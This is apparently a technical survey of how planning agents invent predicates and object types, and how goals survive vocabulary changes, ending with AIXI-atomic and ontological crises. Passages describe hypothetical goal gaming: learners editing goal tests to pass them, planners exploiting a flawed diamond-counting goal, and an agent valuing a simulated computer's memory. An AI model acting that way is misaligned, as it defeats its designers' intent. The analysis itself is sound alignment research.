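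UniPred, built by Wang and colleagues, uses a language model to propose how each low-level action changes a predicate. The value is +1 if the action makes the predicate true, −1 if it makes it false and 0 if it has no effect. `HandEmpty`, for example, would have −1 for picking up a toy and +1 for placing it in a box. UniPred uses these values to train a neural classifier for each predicate, so people don't have to label the data. In every recording of a pick, the classifier for `HandEmpty` should return true before the action and false after it. For an action marked 0, it should return the same value both times. If the classifier can't fit the labels, the proposal is probably wrong, so UniPred sends the error back to the language model, which generates another proposal.

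This feedback matters more than the language model's initial proposals. Averaged over four simulated domains, UniPred solved 94.2% of held-out tasks, but only 25.0% when it used those proposals without refining them. The language model mainly speeds up learning. When Wang and colleagues removed the names of actions and known predicates from the prompt, success on held-out tasks in three domains barely changed (91.9% compared with 92.3%), but learning took about three times as long. In a block-stacking domain, learning also took about three times as long with IVNTR, an earlier method that searches for effect patterns without a language model.

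### Choosing which proposals to keep

A plausible predicate may be useless for planning, so each system tests its candidates on recorded data. SkillWrapper adds a candidate to the vocabulary, relearns the operators and checks them against every recorded attempt. An attempt counts in the candidate's favor if it succeeded when some operator's preconditions held, or failed when none did. The system keeps the candidate if the share of such attempts exceeds a threshold. For candidates meant to capture an effect, it applies the same test to predicted changes.

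In a simulated kitchen, SkillWrapper solved 74% of easy problems and 40% of hard ones, compared with 81% and 58% for operators written by an expert. SkillWrapper also recognized all the impossible problems. When Yang and colleagues had the same model invent predicates in batches from all the images, without contrasting pairs, the success rates were 23% and 2%. The problems are short, with optimal solutions of at most 15 steps, and the averages come from only five runs, but the gap is too large to attribute to chance.

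ExoPredicator searches for the set of predicates Ψ that maximizes a product much like DreamCoder's:

```
p(data | rules(Ψ)) · p(rules(Ψ)) · p(Ψ)
```

Here rules(Ψ) are the best rules the system can find using Ψ, and the last two factors favor simple rules and few predicates. The search starts from an empty set of new predicates and repeatedly adds the one that helps most. Liang and colleagues describe the practical version of the score as a planning metric, which favors predicates that let the planner find plans similar to the demonstrations with less computation.

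The following table shows the percentage of held-out tasks that ExoPredicator solved, the goal predicate that the researchers supplied, and examples of predicates that the system invented.

| Environment | Supplied goal predicate | Invented predicates | Hand-written model | Learned model | Initial model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | `CupFilled` | `JugFilled` | 99.3 | 99.3 | 0.0 |
| Grow | `Grown` | `ColorMatches` | 92.0 | 93.3 | 0.0 |
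| Boil | `HumanHappy` | `JugIsHot`, `JugIsFull`, `NotSpilling` | 100.0 | 92.7 | 0.0 |
| Domino | `Toppled` | `NOT-IsImmovable` | 97.3 | 98.7 | 62.0 |
| Fan | `BallAtLoc` | `FanFaces` | 97.3 | 97.3 | 0.0 |

The last column overstates the value of predicate invention because the initial model also lacks the learned rules and delays. The initial model's 62% on Domino isn't evidence of skill, because it declared most tasks unsolvable, which earns the robot credit on the tasks that are impossible.

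UniPred's selection method also handles predicates that aren't a consistent effect of any one action. For example, the table-cleaning robot must not wipe until no toy is on the table, but picking up a toy makes that true only if that toy was the last one. UniPred therefore applies an operator to the basic facts, such as which toys are on the table, and then computes facts about all toys from the result. UniPred solved 93.4% of held-out tasks in simulation with this step and none without it.

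### Where the goal comes from

In UniPred and ExoPredicator, people supply the goal predicates and the learner has no way to change them. Wang and colleagues define a task as a set of objects, a starting state and a goal, where the goal consists of facts built from a given set of goal predicates. Their algorithm evaluates vocabularies of this form:

```
predicates selected so far + one candidate + goal predicates + static predicates
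```

Static predicates describe things that stay the same throughout a task, such as a toy's color. The search can accept or reject a candidate predicate, but every vocabulary it considers includes the goal predicates. ExoPredicator uses prompts that name the goal predicate, list the existing predicates and request only new ones. The goal therefore stays fixed while influencing which predicates the system invents.

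Both systems build on Silver and colleagues' 2023 method. Yang and colleagues list it among the methods that require an initial set of predicates, such as goal predicates, and Wang and colleagues take their notation and their planning-based score from it. Silver is also an author of the UniPred and ExoPredicator papers, so their agreement about the goal reflects a convention within one research program more than independent decisions. The convention is also practical, because a planner needs a way to recognize a finished task. Wang and colleagues cite the 2023 work to show that planning with only goal and static predicates can be intractable, and the obvious remedy is to keep those predicates and add others.

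Crespo-Fernández and colleagues don't explain how they give their planner its goal. If the goal uses only the original predicates, it is safe, because the agent defines new predicates without redefining old ones. A goal that used an invented predicate such as p5 would be less safe, because the agent compresses its rules and discards some after every step.

SkillWrapper has no goal predicates. The user instead gives low-level goal states, which the system translates into its learned predicates before planning. The symbolic form of the goal therefore changes as the system learns more predicates. Until it has a predicate for spread peanut butter, plain bread and spread bread may have the same abstract description, and a planner that starts with plain bread and has spread bread as its goal could return an empty plan. Adding the predicate corrects this, but a new predicate could also make the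 goal stricter than the user intended. If the goal image happens to show a closed cupboard, and the system later invents a predicate for closed cupboards, a planner that has to match the whole description will close the cupboard as well.

### What a fixed goal predicate protects

If the goal predicate is fixed, adding predicates extends the vocabulary without changing the goal's symbol or its test. However many predicates ExoPredicator adds, `Grown` still applies to the same type of object and uses the same test. Fixing the goal also prevents a learner from speeding up planning by editing the test to make the goal easier to satisfy. UniPred's score could otherwise reward such edits, because it favors vocabularies that let the planner find plans quickly. The score also compares the plans with demonstrations, which would penalize crude edits, but only on the training tasks.

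The learner still has to discover what makes the goal test return true, and it can get this wrong. In the Boil tasks, ExoPredicator learned that `HumanHappy` becomes true when the jug is full and hot, the burner and faucet are off, the robot's hand is empty and nothing has spilled. It also learned that water spills from a running faucet with no jug under it, but not that a full jug overflows. Liang and colleagues give this gap as one reason it failed some tasks. An error like this leaves the goal intact but produces a bad plan, which the robot can detect because `HumanHappy` stays false after it carries out the plan.

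The robot has a harder time detecting that the goal test itself is wrong, because it has no other measure of success. `HumanHappy` is an extreme case, since the conditions above describe a successfully boiled jug of water and have little to do with whether anyone is happy. Even a test with a more accurate name may fail on unfamiliar inputs. Wang and colleagues tested UniPred's classifiers for `InBox` and `HandEmpty` on 100 real images each, with new objects and backgrounds. The classifiers trained on the original 20 demonstrations had limited robustness, especially `HandEmpty`. Expanding the training set twentyfold through data augmentation brought accuracy to 97% for `InBox` and 88% for `HandEmpty`.

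Wang and colleagues don't identify either of these as a goal predicate, but a goal test based on images would have the same problem. If a goal requires three toys to be in the box, and the test is right 97% of the time for each toy independently, it is right about all three only 91% of the time. UniPred observes, acts and replans until the goal is satisfied or its planning budget runs out, so if the test wrongly returns true, the robot stops with a toy still on the table.

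## How a learner adds new object types

A new type can change which objects the state contains, whereas `carbon_neighbours` and `ColorMatches` describe objects that were already there. Suppose the learner in the running example adds a Bond type, so that each chemical bond becomes an object. Programs can now count bonds, express rules about every bond, give bonds attributes and relate one bond to another. A neopentane molecule used to consist of 17 objects, all atoms, and now consists of 33. The diamond goal still returns 1 because it counts only Atoms. But a goal of having as few objects as possible would return a different number for the same molecule, even though nobody had edited it.

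### Built types and postulated types

Bond is a built type, because a bond is just a pair of atoms for which the old relation `bonded` holds. Any statement about bonds therefore has a translation into the old vocabulary. "Two bonds share an atom", for example, becomes "an atom is bonded to two different atoms". Neopentane contains 30 such pairs of bonds, six at each carbon, and a program that knows only about atoms can count the same 30. (Logicians have exact results on which constructions allow this kind of translation.)

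Nucleus is a postulated type because its members are not combinations of old objects. If a state has ten uranium atoms, each of which may contain either of two nuclei, the old schema has one description of it, and 2¹⁰ = 1,024 new descriptions match that one. When the learner adds Bond, exactly one new description matches each old one.

Each of these two sorts of type serves one of the two reasons for changing a schema. A built type can make programs shorter but, like a predicate defined in terms of older ones, it can't distinguish two states that have the same description in the old schema. A postulated type can distinguish them, but the learner then has to infer from evidence which of the 1,024 descriptions is right.

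A learner can also sort the objects it already has into finer types. If it calls every Atom with element 6 a Carbon, it has built the new type from an existing attribute. If it divides uranium atoms into two types based on how they decay, each atom's type is a latent variable, an unobserved quantity used in a model to explain observations.

### Clustering with an open number of types

The model in *Learning systems of concepts with an infinite relational model* (Kemp, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2006) takes one or more sets of entities, along with records of which relations hold between them. It infers the kinds of entity in each set and which relations are likely between kinds. It also infers the number of kinds from the data, whereas many clustering methods need the user to specify the number of groups. Kemp and colleagues applied the model to kinship systems and political data, among other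 things.

The model considers the entities one at a time. After it has assigned n objects, of which n_c belong to type c, the prior probabilities for the next object are:

```
P(joins existing type c) = n_c / (n + α)
P(starts a new type)     = α / (n + α)
```

The number α determines how readily new types appear. With α = 1, the tenth object starts a new type with probability 1/10, and the hundredth with probability 1/100. The average number of types under this prior grows slowly, from about 2.9 for 10 objects to 5.2 for 100 and 7.5 for 1,000.

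The relations can easily outweigh this prior. For each pair of types, the model has a probability that a relation holds between their members. Suppose every pair among nine liquids mixes, the model has put all nine in one type, and each mixing probability has a uniform prior. A tenth liquid mixes with none of the nine. If it belonged to the existing type, the probability of these nine failures, given the 36 pairs that mixed, would be about one in 1.1 billion. If it belonged to a new type, the probability would be 1/10. Multiplying by the prior probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 gives odds of about 12 million to one in favor of a new type. If the tenth liquid had mixed with all nine others, the odds would have been about 72 to one in favor of the existing type.

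The user fixes the sets of entities and the relations, and the model learns the types and how those types are connected. It can also drop a type, because every way of dividing the entities has a positive prior probability. If further experiments showed that the tenth liquid mixes after all, the model could put it back with the others.

*Variational Particle Approximations* (2014) describes a key assumption that each entity belongs to exactly one cluster. *Hierarchical Infinite Relational Model* (2021) adds that the same clusters must serve every relation. If the liquids fall into three groups by what they mix with and two groups by what they react with, the model may need six types to capture both, none of which would correspond to "liquids that mix with water".

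The model only sorts entities that somebody has already listed, which is a more serious restriction for a learner that needs nuclei. It could separate the two kinds of uranium atom if it had data on a relation in which they differ. But its list would still contain only atoms, so it would have no nuclei to count or to connect with one another.

### Grouping objects by what actions do to them

An agent can gather its own evidence about types by acting. In *Autonomous Learning of Object-Centric Abstractions for High-Level Planning*, James, Rosman and Konidaris (2022) group objects by how the agent's skills affect them. The agent starts with a set of skills and a scene already divided into objects. It receives a separate list of features, or a separate image, for each object. It doesn't know what any of the objects are, or whether any two are of the same kind.

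The agent tries its skills at random and records what happens. It then splits each skill into versions, so that the outcome of a version no longer depends on the state in which the agent started it. In a room with two doors, "open a door" becomes "open door 1" and "open door 2". For each version, the agent learns when it can use the skill and how the skill changes each object. The changes that the versions of a skill o make to an object i form the object's effect profile:

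```
EffectProfile(i, o) = { effect of o(1) on i, ..., effect of o(n) on i }
```

Two objects have the same type if their profiles match for every skill. Suppose a room contains two identical doors and a block, and the agent's only skill is opening doors. The first door's profile is {opens, no effect}, the second's is {no effect, opens}, and the block's is {no effect, no effect}. Order doesn't matter in a set, so the doors match. The agent merges them into one type and replaces the facts `open1` and `open2` with a single predicate that takes any door.

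On a task with three blocks and a robot hand, this procedure put the blocks in one type and the hand in another, and reduced 30 action rules to 6. In a series of five Minecraft tasks, the agent received images of the objects, reused rules about types it had already learned, and needed fewer samples for each new task.

A larger test shows how much the types depend on the agent's experience. In a crafting game with 23 objects, the agent found six types after 20 episodes, none of which matched categories such as grass and iron. One type contained objects that the agent can pick up and use in crafting. Another contained objects that it can pick up but not use in crafting, and this type existed only because the agent had never seen those objects used. If the agent recomputed the profiles after seeing them used, it could move them to the first type, leaving the second empty.

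The types were also too coarse to plan with on their own. The agent put all three workshops in one type because none of its skills changed a workshop, but it could make a bridge at only one of them, so it had to add the identities of individual objects to its rules. James and colleagues acknowledge that grouping objects by how skills affect them ignores both the conditions for using a skill and interactions among several objects.

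Objects of the same type must have matching profiles for every skill, so learning a new skill can split a type but never merge two. An agent that can only lift and stack things may have a single type for diamonds and glass beads of the same size and weight. Either one would satisfy a goal written over that type. If the agent then learned to scratch surfaces, the type would split into one for diamonds and one for glass beads.

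*Joint Discovery of Object and Action Symbols through Effect Prediction* (2026) describes a robot that learns both skills and object categories, starting from random interaction. To classify an unfamiliar object, the robot interacts with it briefly and compares the effects with those it already knows. Its skills transferred to new objects better this way than when it matched objects by appearance alone.

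### Classes in synthesized code

Unlike DreamCoder, a system that writes Python can add types, since a class definition introduces a new kind of object:

```
class Nucleus:
    protons: int
    neutrons: int
```

Writing the class is easy, but the program also needs code that creates one Nucleus object for each nucleus in the world. Neither the class definition nor a description in terms of atoms and bonds contains the information needed to create these objects.

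In *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent*, Tang, Key and Ellis (2024) built an agent that writes a Python program to represent what it knows about its environment and revises the program as it acts. The program has to explain the agent's interactions so far. It also has to be optimistic, a logical constraint which roughly means that, if the program is right, a planner can find a way to reach a reward. An optimistic program may contain a guess that the agent has not yet tested, and following the plan tests it. The agent needed less experience than deep reinforcement learning and less computation than agents that consult a language model as they act. It could also adapt to a new environment by editing its code.

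Tang and colleagues tested WorldCoder on gridworlds and task-planning problems. Simulators for such problems usually label each object with its type, such as key, door or wall. The agent then gets the object types from the simulator and learns how objects of those types behave. A later edit can remove a class, because a program without it still meets the two requirements if it explains the data equally well and allows a route to a reward.

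*PoE-World* (2025) builds its world model from many small programs, called experts, each of which predicts some aspect of what happens next. The model multiplies the probabilities that the experts assign to each outcome, then rescales the products so that they add up to 1. If two equally weighted experts give probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6 that a ball will move left, the products are 0.48 for moving left and 0.08 for not moving left, so the combined probability of moving left is about 0.86. Keeping the experts as separate programs makes it easy to add or delete one without rewriting the rest of the model.

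The system learned from demonstrations of two Atari games, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. In Montezuma's Revenge, earning a positive reward requires collecting a key, which never happened in the demonstration. The agent that planned with the learned model was the only method in the comparison to earn a positive reward, and it also succeeded in an altered version of the game. The altered versions rearrange types of object that appear in the demonstration, so the result is evidence that the learned rules apply in new arrangements, but not that the system can handle a new type.

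*PoE-World* also reports how accurately the model predicts the attributes of objects in the next observation. Scoring these predictions requires a correct list of objects and attributes for each frame, which must come from a source other than the model being tested. The experts therefore predict how the listed objects change, and deleting an expert removes a rule without changing the list.

### Vocabularies proposed by language models

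A language model can suggest types without any observations, because it has learned many words for kinds of things. *Agent2World* (Hu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) starts from a written description of an environment. One language-model agent searches the web for missing details, another writes the world model, and two more test it and report errors for the next attempt. The output is a Python program or a model in PDDL, a standard language for planning problems.

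On 103 planning domains, with GPT-4.1-mini in every role, 93.1% of the resulting models were executable, compared with 45.5% when the language model wrote each one in a single attempt. Hu and colleagues also compared the models' contents with reference models, using the F1 score, which penalizes both missing and spurious items. The score was 87.2% for predicates, 63.7% for the preconditions of actions and 68.2% for their effects. Naming the vocabulary seems easier than getting the rules right, as expected when the description supplies many of the words. The unit tests are based on the same description, so they are unlikely to reveal that the description left out a type the environment needs. The agent that writes the model can rename or delete a type during any round of repair.

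*EvoOntology* (Chong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar process to a vocabulary that stays in use. The system helps a language-model agent answer questions from databases and files. It keeps successive versions of an ontology, each with three layers. The content layer holds Terms, which name concepts such as Card and Legality, and relations between Terms, including hierarchies. It also holds Mappings, which link each Term to columns in the data, as well as constraints and evidence. The schema layer determines the format of these entries, and the tool layer determines how the agent looks them up. An object schema, in the sense used so far, corresponds mainly to the Terms and their relations in the content layer.

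A language model builds the first version by finding concepts that recur in the training tasks and checking each one against the data. It then studies records of the agent's successes and failures and proposes edits, each of which can add, revise or remove entries in only one layer. The system keeps the new version only if its score on validation tasks exceeds the old version's by a fixed margin.

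In one case, the agent had to find trading cards that are banned in a particular game format. The ontology contained Card and Legality, but it didn't define the values in the `status` column or record that a card's status depends on the format. The accepted edit added a Term called Legality Status Code, linked it to the column, and added a constraint requiring any search for banned cards to also specify the format. The edit was an extension because it left Card and Legality unchanged.

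On a benchmark of open-ended research in company data, Chong and colleagues report an average accuracy across four language models of 69.5% without an ontology, 81.8% with the first version and 89.5% with the final one. With GPT-5.6-sol, the number of Terms grew from 61 to 80 over five accepted rounds. When the system accepted every proposed edit without validation, accuracy ended at 78.3%, below that of the first version. Even with validation, accuracy fell to 78.2% when the system could edit only the content and to 73.1% when it could edit only the schema layer, apparently because some edits that helped on the validation tasks lowered accuracy on new ones.

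The resulting vocabulary also depended on which language model used it. Chong and colleagues compared the lists of Terms that grew from the same starting version under different models. Any two lists shared at most 62% of their combined Terms. Some of the difference may be only in naming, since two models can name the same concept differently. But every model did at least 5.7 percentage points worse with an ontology developed for another model.

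The Mappings were the most useful entries, since removing them from the final ontology lowered accuracy by 13.4 points, more than removing any other kind. The system adds a concept only after checking it against the data, so its types are mostly built from existing columns and rows. Validation on tasks, like a rule that prunes unused symbols, can remove a Term even if someone's goal mentions it.

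*OntoAct* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this risk by fixing the types before learning begins. Its system receives a schema of entity types, relations, observable attributes and permitted rule forms. A language model then reads old records, such as factory maintenance logs, and proposes facts and general rules. A symbolic check rejects any proposal that doesn't fit the schema or has no source in the records. Types therefore can't disappear during learning, so a goal written over the schema keeps all its terms.

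The system performed well despite its fixed schema. Lee and colleagues tested it on simulated factories with hidden faults. It repaired 78.6% of the faults in small plants, 83.3% in medium ones and 90.0% in large ones. The strongest alternative, which stores its rules in ordinary language, repaired 64.3%, 66.7% and 65.0%. But the schema limits the explanations the agent can consider. Each hypothesis is a set of conditions on observable attributes of known entities, such as a machine configured to make the wrong product. If a machine stopped because of an internal part missing from the schema, the agent could perhaps fix the problem by replacing the whole machine, but it couldn't state what was wrong.

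### Detecting the members of a new type

A type is of little use to an agent that cannot tell when its members are present. For a built type, the agent's existing detectors are enough. If it can recognize atoms and can tell when two are bonded, it can recognize bonds, although any mistake about atoms carries over to bonds. For a postulated type, the agent has to find a new way to get from raw observations to a list of objects.

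A learner can add an object type by training a detector on labeled examples. In *Efficient Exploration and Discriminative World Model Learning with an Object-Centric Abstraction*, GX-Chen, Marino and Fergus (2025) gave agents a mapping from observations to items and their attributes. These agents did better at crafting games and dungeon exploration than agents without the mapping. They also showed that supervised learning can produce the mapping, given examples whose items are correctly labeled. People can label keys and doors, but a learner that has only just postulated nuclei has nobody to label them.

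The other way is to infer the new objects from their effects, which may reveal how many there are but not which is which. An atom of the shorter-lived uranium isotope has roughly a one in a billion chance of decaying in a given year, and an atom of the longer-lived isotope has about a one in 6.5 billion chance. Watching a single atom for a year will almost certainly not reveal which isotope it is. But a trillion atoms would produce about 990 decays a year if all were the first isotope and about 150 if all were the second, so a count of 570 suggests an even mixture.

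A learner with this evidence could evaluate a goal to enrich the sample, because that goal depends only on the proportion of each isotope. It could not evaluate a goal about one particular atom's nucleus without an instrument that responds to single nuclei, such as one that measures their mass. Both goals have a definite meaning in the new schema, because each possible state specifies every nucleus.

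## Extensions that keep the goal's definition, and why that can miss the world

If a learner only adds symbols it can define from old ones, every goal over the old schema keeps its value in every state. Any goal written with the new symbols also has an equivalent in the old vocabulary. These are standard results in logic, and they cover both named functions such as `carbon_neighbours` and built types such as Bond. They don't guarantee that the goal still concerns the things its author had in mind.

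### Replacing a defined symbol

Barrett and Halvorson (2015), in *Morita Equivalence*, present the results for first-order logic, the standard logic of "and", "not", "for all" and "there exists", in a version that gives every object a type. A theory is a set of statements in this logic, such as the rules of a world model. An explicit definition of a new predicate p has the form

```
for all x,  p(x) if and only if φ(x)
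```

where φ contains only old symbols. Definitions of functions are similar, but the old theory must also imply that φ gives exactly one value for each input. A learner can't define `partner(a)` as "the atom bonded to a", for example, because the central carbon in neopentane has four of them.

A definitional extension is the old theory plus one explicit definition for each new symbol. It has three useful properties:

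- Each state that the old theory allows has exactly one description in the new vocabulary.
- Every formula in the new vocabulary is equivalent to one in the old vocabulary. Logicians call this eliminability.
- The new theory implies exactly the same old-vocabulary statements as the old theory did. Logicians call such a theory a conservative extension.

Suppose the learner adds two functions to the running example and someone rewrites the diamond goal to use them:

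```
carbon_neighbours(a) = the number of atoms b such that
                       bonded(a, b) and element(b) = 6
diamond_site(a)      = element(a) = 6 and carbon_neighbours(a) = 4

goal(s) = the number of atoms a in s such that diamond_site(a)
```

Replacing `diamond_site` with its definition gives "the number of atoms a such that element(a) = 6 and carbon_neighbours(a) = 4". Replacing `carbon_neighbours` gives the original goal. The theorem still applies to the goal, even though the theorem is about formulas that are true or false and the goal returns a number. First-order logic can express "exactly four" as four different atoms of the right kind and no fifth, and two formulas that are true of the same atoms give the same count.

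Recursive functions need more care. If the definition of `map` contains `map`, replacing the name with its definition brings the name back, and the process never ends. In the experiment that started from 1959 Lisp, Ellis and colleagues gave DreamCoder the Y combinator, a primitive that handles recursion, so the system could define `map` without mentioning `map`.

Replacement can also produce very long programs. If a library has 20 functions and each one after the first calls the previous one twice, the last function written out in full contains 2¹⁹ = 524,288 copies of the first. The agent doesn't need the long version, since the short one returns the same number, but a person who wants to read the goal in its original terms might need it.

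### Types built out of old ones

A definitional extension can't add types. Barrett and Halvorson therefore allow four ways of building new types from old ones, and call a theory that uses them a Morita extension.

| Construction | Members | Example | Number in neopentane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | ordered pairs of old objects | pairs of Atoms | 17 × 17 = 289 |
| Disjoint union | the members of two types together | Atoms and pairs of Atoms | 17 + 289 = 306 |
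| Subtype | old objects that satisfy a formula | Atoms with element 6 | 5 |
| Quotient | groups of old objects that count as equivalent | Atoms grouped by element | 2 |

The learner builds Bond in three steps. It forms all 289 ordered pairs of atoms, then keeps the pairs (a, b) for which `bonded(a, b)` holds. This leaves 32 pairs, because each bond appears once in each direction. Finally, it treats (a, b) and (b, a) as the same object, which leaves the 16 bonds.

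Barrett and Halvorson prove that Morita extensions have nearly the same three properties. Each old state still has a single new description, apart from the choice of which objects stand for the new type's members. The new theory is still conservative, a result that Tsementzis (2015), in *A Syntactic Characterization of Morita Equivalence*, also states for a class known as coherent theories. And every complete sentence about bonds has a translation into a sentence about atoms. The same method works for a goal of making carbon–carbon bonds:

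```
In terms of bonds:
goal(s) = the number of Bonds z in s such that
          both atoms of z have element 6

In terms of atoms:
goal(s) = half the number of ordered pairs (a, b) of Atoms in s such that
          bonded(a, b), element(a) = 6 and element(b) = 6
```

Neopentane has four such bonds and eight such pairs, so both versions return 4. If the goal is to preserve one particular bond z, the agent must first record which two atoms z joins, because the old vocabulary has no way to refer to z. It can then translate "z is intact" as "those two atoms are bonded".

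The theorems don't cover every type a program can define. Barrett and Halvorson require every type to have at least one member, so a learner could define Carbon only if every possible state contained carbon. This matters little in practice because a program can handle an empty list. The theorems also don't cover the natural definition of Molecule, which groups atoms linked by a chain of bonds, because no first-order formula expresses "a chain of any length". But a program can follow the chain, and the atoms and bonds still determine the molecules, so a goal about molecules has an equivalent program over atoms.

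Barrett and Halvorson conclude that a Morita extension "says no more" than the original theory. Philosophers have challenged this claim, and the goal of having as few objects as possible gives one reason to doubt it, since adding Bond changed that goal's value. The theorems don't apply to this goal because each "for all" and "there exists" in this logic ranges over a single type, so no formula can refer to objects of every type, including types that don't exist yet. Ordinary programming languages allow such goals, so a programmer who wants the theorems' guarantee has to avoid them.

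### Why postulated types get no guarantee

Nucleus has no explicit definition in terms of atoms, elements and bonds, so the theorems don't apply to it. A goal of enriching a uranium sample can't be translated into the old vocabulary, which can't distinguish the isotopes. The diamond goal keeps its definition anyway, because the learner has kept Atom, `element` and `bonded`.

The new theory may not be conservative, though. Suppose the old rules say that atoms never change element. After adding Nucleus, the learner discovers that carbon-14 decays into nitrogen with a half-life of about 5,700 years, and adds a rule that changes the atom's element from 6 to 7. When an atom decays deep inside a diamond, the goal's count falls by five, because the nitrogen atom no longer counts and neither do its four neighbors, which now have only three carbon neighbors each. The goal is the same function as before,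 but an agent that has to keep the count high for thousands of years now has a reason to avoid carbon-14.

A designer would want this behavior. A learner usually postulates a type because its old predictions were wrong, so adding the type would be of little use if it changed none of the learner's conclusions about atoms.

### The same goal can lead to different behavior

Even a definitional extension can change what an agent does, because the library determines which programs are short, and so which ones the learner favors and finds first. This affects both the agent's plans and its hypotheses about the world.

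Suppose two hypotheses fit every experiment but disagree about an untried furnace. Hypothesis A predicts that it will produce diamond, and hypothesis B predicts graphite. In a vocabulary of 20 symbols, A takes 8 symbols and B takes 10, so A's prior is 20² = 400 times as high as B's. The agent then stores a function that replaces six of B's symbols with one. The vocabulary now has 21 symbols and B takes only 5 of them to write, so B's prior is 21³ = 9,261 times as high as A's. The agent has made no new observations and both hypotheses mean what they did before, but it now expects graphite and will probably leave the furnace alone.

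Examples often fit more than one pattern. Ellis and colleagues showed DreamCoder strings such as -00:16:05.9 and -00:19:52.9, and it inferred a pattern that also generates -00:93:53.2. Someone who read these as times would have inferred a pattern that limits the minutes to 59.

Learning a subroutine can change which plan an agent chooses because the agent's search is limited. An agent that can check 100 million plans, with 20 possible actions at each step, can check every plan of up to six steps (about 67 million). Suppose the best of these plans makes neopentane, which earns one point per molecule because of the flaw in the goal's definition, and making diamond takes twelve steps. The agent makes neopentane. If it then learns a subroutine that shortens the diamond plan to six steps, the number of plans of up to six steps rises to about 90 million. The agent can still check them all, so it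 makes diamond instead. A different subroutine could have shortened a plan that exploits a worse loophole, allowing the agent to find that plan.

DreamCoder's tower-building tasks show how a learned library affects search. In each of the 107 tasks, the system received a picture of a block tower and had to write a program that made a simulated hand build it. DreamCoder learned routines for arches, staircases and bridges, then solved nearly all the held-out tasks, while none of the alternatives in the comparison solved more than 60% with the same targets. But these tasks required an exact copy, so they don't show how a library affects the choice between different ways of satisfying a looser goal.

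With unlimited time and the same predictions, a planner would find equally good plans with either library. The predictions could differ because the library also affects the prior, but enough evidence would usually correct that.

### An agent that can only believe in atoms

The problem is more serious when the old vocabulary cannot describe the world directly and the agent cannot adopt another. Arbital illustrates this with AIXI-atomic, a variant of AIXI. While AIXI considers every program that might predict its sensor readings, AIXI-atomic considers only simulated universes made of classical atoms, as physicists might have imagined them before they knew about nuclei. Its utility function counts carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms.

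The thought experiment generously assumes that the agent has more computing power than it could ever need, and that its classical rules reproduce everything the programmers had observed when they built the agent, if necessary through ad hoc exceptions. It also assumes that the agent has a fixed rule for converting the simulated light that reaches its webcam into predicted readings, so the agent knows how each imagined universe would look.

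The agent then sees the results of experiments in nuclear and quantum physics. It can't conclude that atoms have parts, because none of its hypotheses contain anything smaller than an atom. But atoms can form a computer, and a computer can simulate quantum physics. According to Arbital, the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence is therefore that an enormous computer made of classical atoms simulates our physics and sends the results to the webcam.

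The giant computer hypothesis seems absurd, but it can overcome its low prior if it predicts observations well enough. Suppose it takes 1,000 more bits to describe than a simpler atomic universe, which makes its prior 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times lower. If it gives each new observation twice the probability that the simpler hypothesis does, the two are equally probable after 1,000 observations. After 1,100, the giant computer hypothesis is 2¹⁰⁰ times as probable.

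The goal's definition hasn't changed, and it still returns a definite number for every universe the agent can imagine. But it now counts carbon atoms in the universe that contains the computer. On this hypothesis, a diamond in a jeweler's window is a pattern in the computer's memory, which may not contain any carbon. Arbital says it isn't obvious what the agent would do next. If the imagined computer stored each 1 as a cluster of bonded carbon atoms, for instance, the agent would favor actions that filled the memory with 1s, whatever those actions did to our diamonds.

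Arbital also describes the failure in terms of what the agent values. Imagine a second agent that can believe in universes made of quarks, but whose utility function gives all of them the same value c:

```
expected utility of action a
    = (sum over atomic universes h of P(h) · U(h, a))
      + P(quark universes) · c
```

The last term is the same for every action, so it can't affect the choice. Only the atomic universes matter, just as they would if the agent gave quark universes a probability of zero. AIXI-atomic therefore behaves like an agent that understands modern physics but is indifferent to diamonds made of quarks.

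### Library learners with fixed base types

DreamCoder can't add base types, so an agent with the same kind of learner might fail in the same way. Whether it does depends on where the learner can store information that atoms, elements and bonds don't capture. DreamCoder's own tasks don't test this, because they don't include a goal over states of a world.

Suppose the learner needs to record which isotope each uranium atom is. If its language includes numbers and lists, as DreamCoder's does, it can store a list such as [92, 143] alongside an atom, for 92 protons and 143 neutrons. It has then postulated a nucleus without adding a type, much as DreamCoder did with forces. The atoms are still there, so the goal still counts them. But if the learner later moves everything into lists and stops creating Atoms, the goal will have nothing to count.

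A stricter language might allow states to contain only atoms and bonds. The learner would then have to record the isotope using more atoms. It could postulate an invisible atom of a fictitious element 200 beside each atom of the lighter isotope, and the diamond goal would ignore these markers. But if each marker were a hidden cluster of five carbons arranged like those in neopentane, it would add 1 to the goal's value, and the agent could raise that value by enriching uranium. AIXI-atomic's giant computer is a much larger marker of the same sort.

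A designer can prevent this by allowing only atoms that an instrument has detected. With the scanner from the running example, a state would contain one Atom for each token the scanner recorded, and the learner couldn't add others. The goal would stay tied to whatever the scanner detects, but the learner would have to use an averaged decay rate. AIXI-atomic has no such restriction because it infers every atom from its webcam.

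Limited computing power also offers some protection. Even DreamCoder's sorting program, written in the original primitives, was too long for brute-force search to find, and a description of a computer that simulates quantum physics would be far longer. A practical learner would probably accumulate ad hoc exceptions instead. But library learning is designed to make long programs easier to find, so this protection weakens as the library grows.

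*Ontological Crisis in Humans*, by Wei Dai, suggests that people may cope with new physics by keeping their ontologies and utility functions and adding heuristics that use formulas from the new physics in limited circumstances. A library learner does much the same when it adds a routine for nuclear decay but continues to describe the world in atoms. Wei Dai doesn't present this as a solution. Fully confronting the crisis would mean basing our model of the world on actual physics and translating our utility functions to match, which we have little idea how to do.

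### Whether a fixed ontology avoids the crisis

Stuart Armstrong's *AI ontology crises* (2011) discusses how badly an agent might behave if a change of ontology scrambled its goal. A commenter on the LessWrong post objected that some of these agents would never face such a change. If the designers specify an agent's prior and its utility function in the same ontology, the agent can never abandon that ontology. It will become more and more confused, or it will model its observations in the original terms if its prior is expressive enough. In both cases, the utility function still applies unchanged.

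The commenter is right that such an agent faces no translation problem, because it has no second ontology to translate into. This is consistent with de Blanc, who describes a crisis only for agents that may upgrade or replace their ontologies. But the commenter also accepted that a utility function written by human designers might no longer correspond to reality as they intended. AIXI-atomic is an example, so a fixed ontology can preserve a goal's definition even when the goal no longer refers to what its designers meant.

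The commenter thought it quite unlikely that designers would specify a prior and a utility function in the same ontology. But in systems that invent predicates for planning, people write the goal in the learner's starting vocabulary, so the observation applies to these systems as long as they keep that vocabulary.

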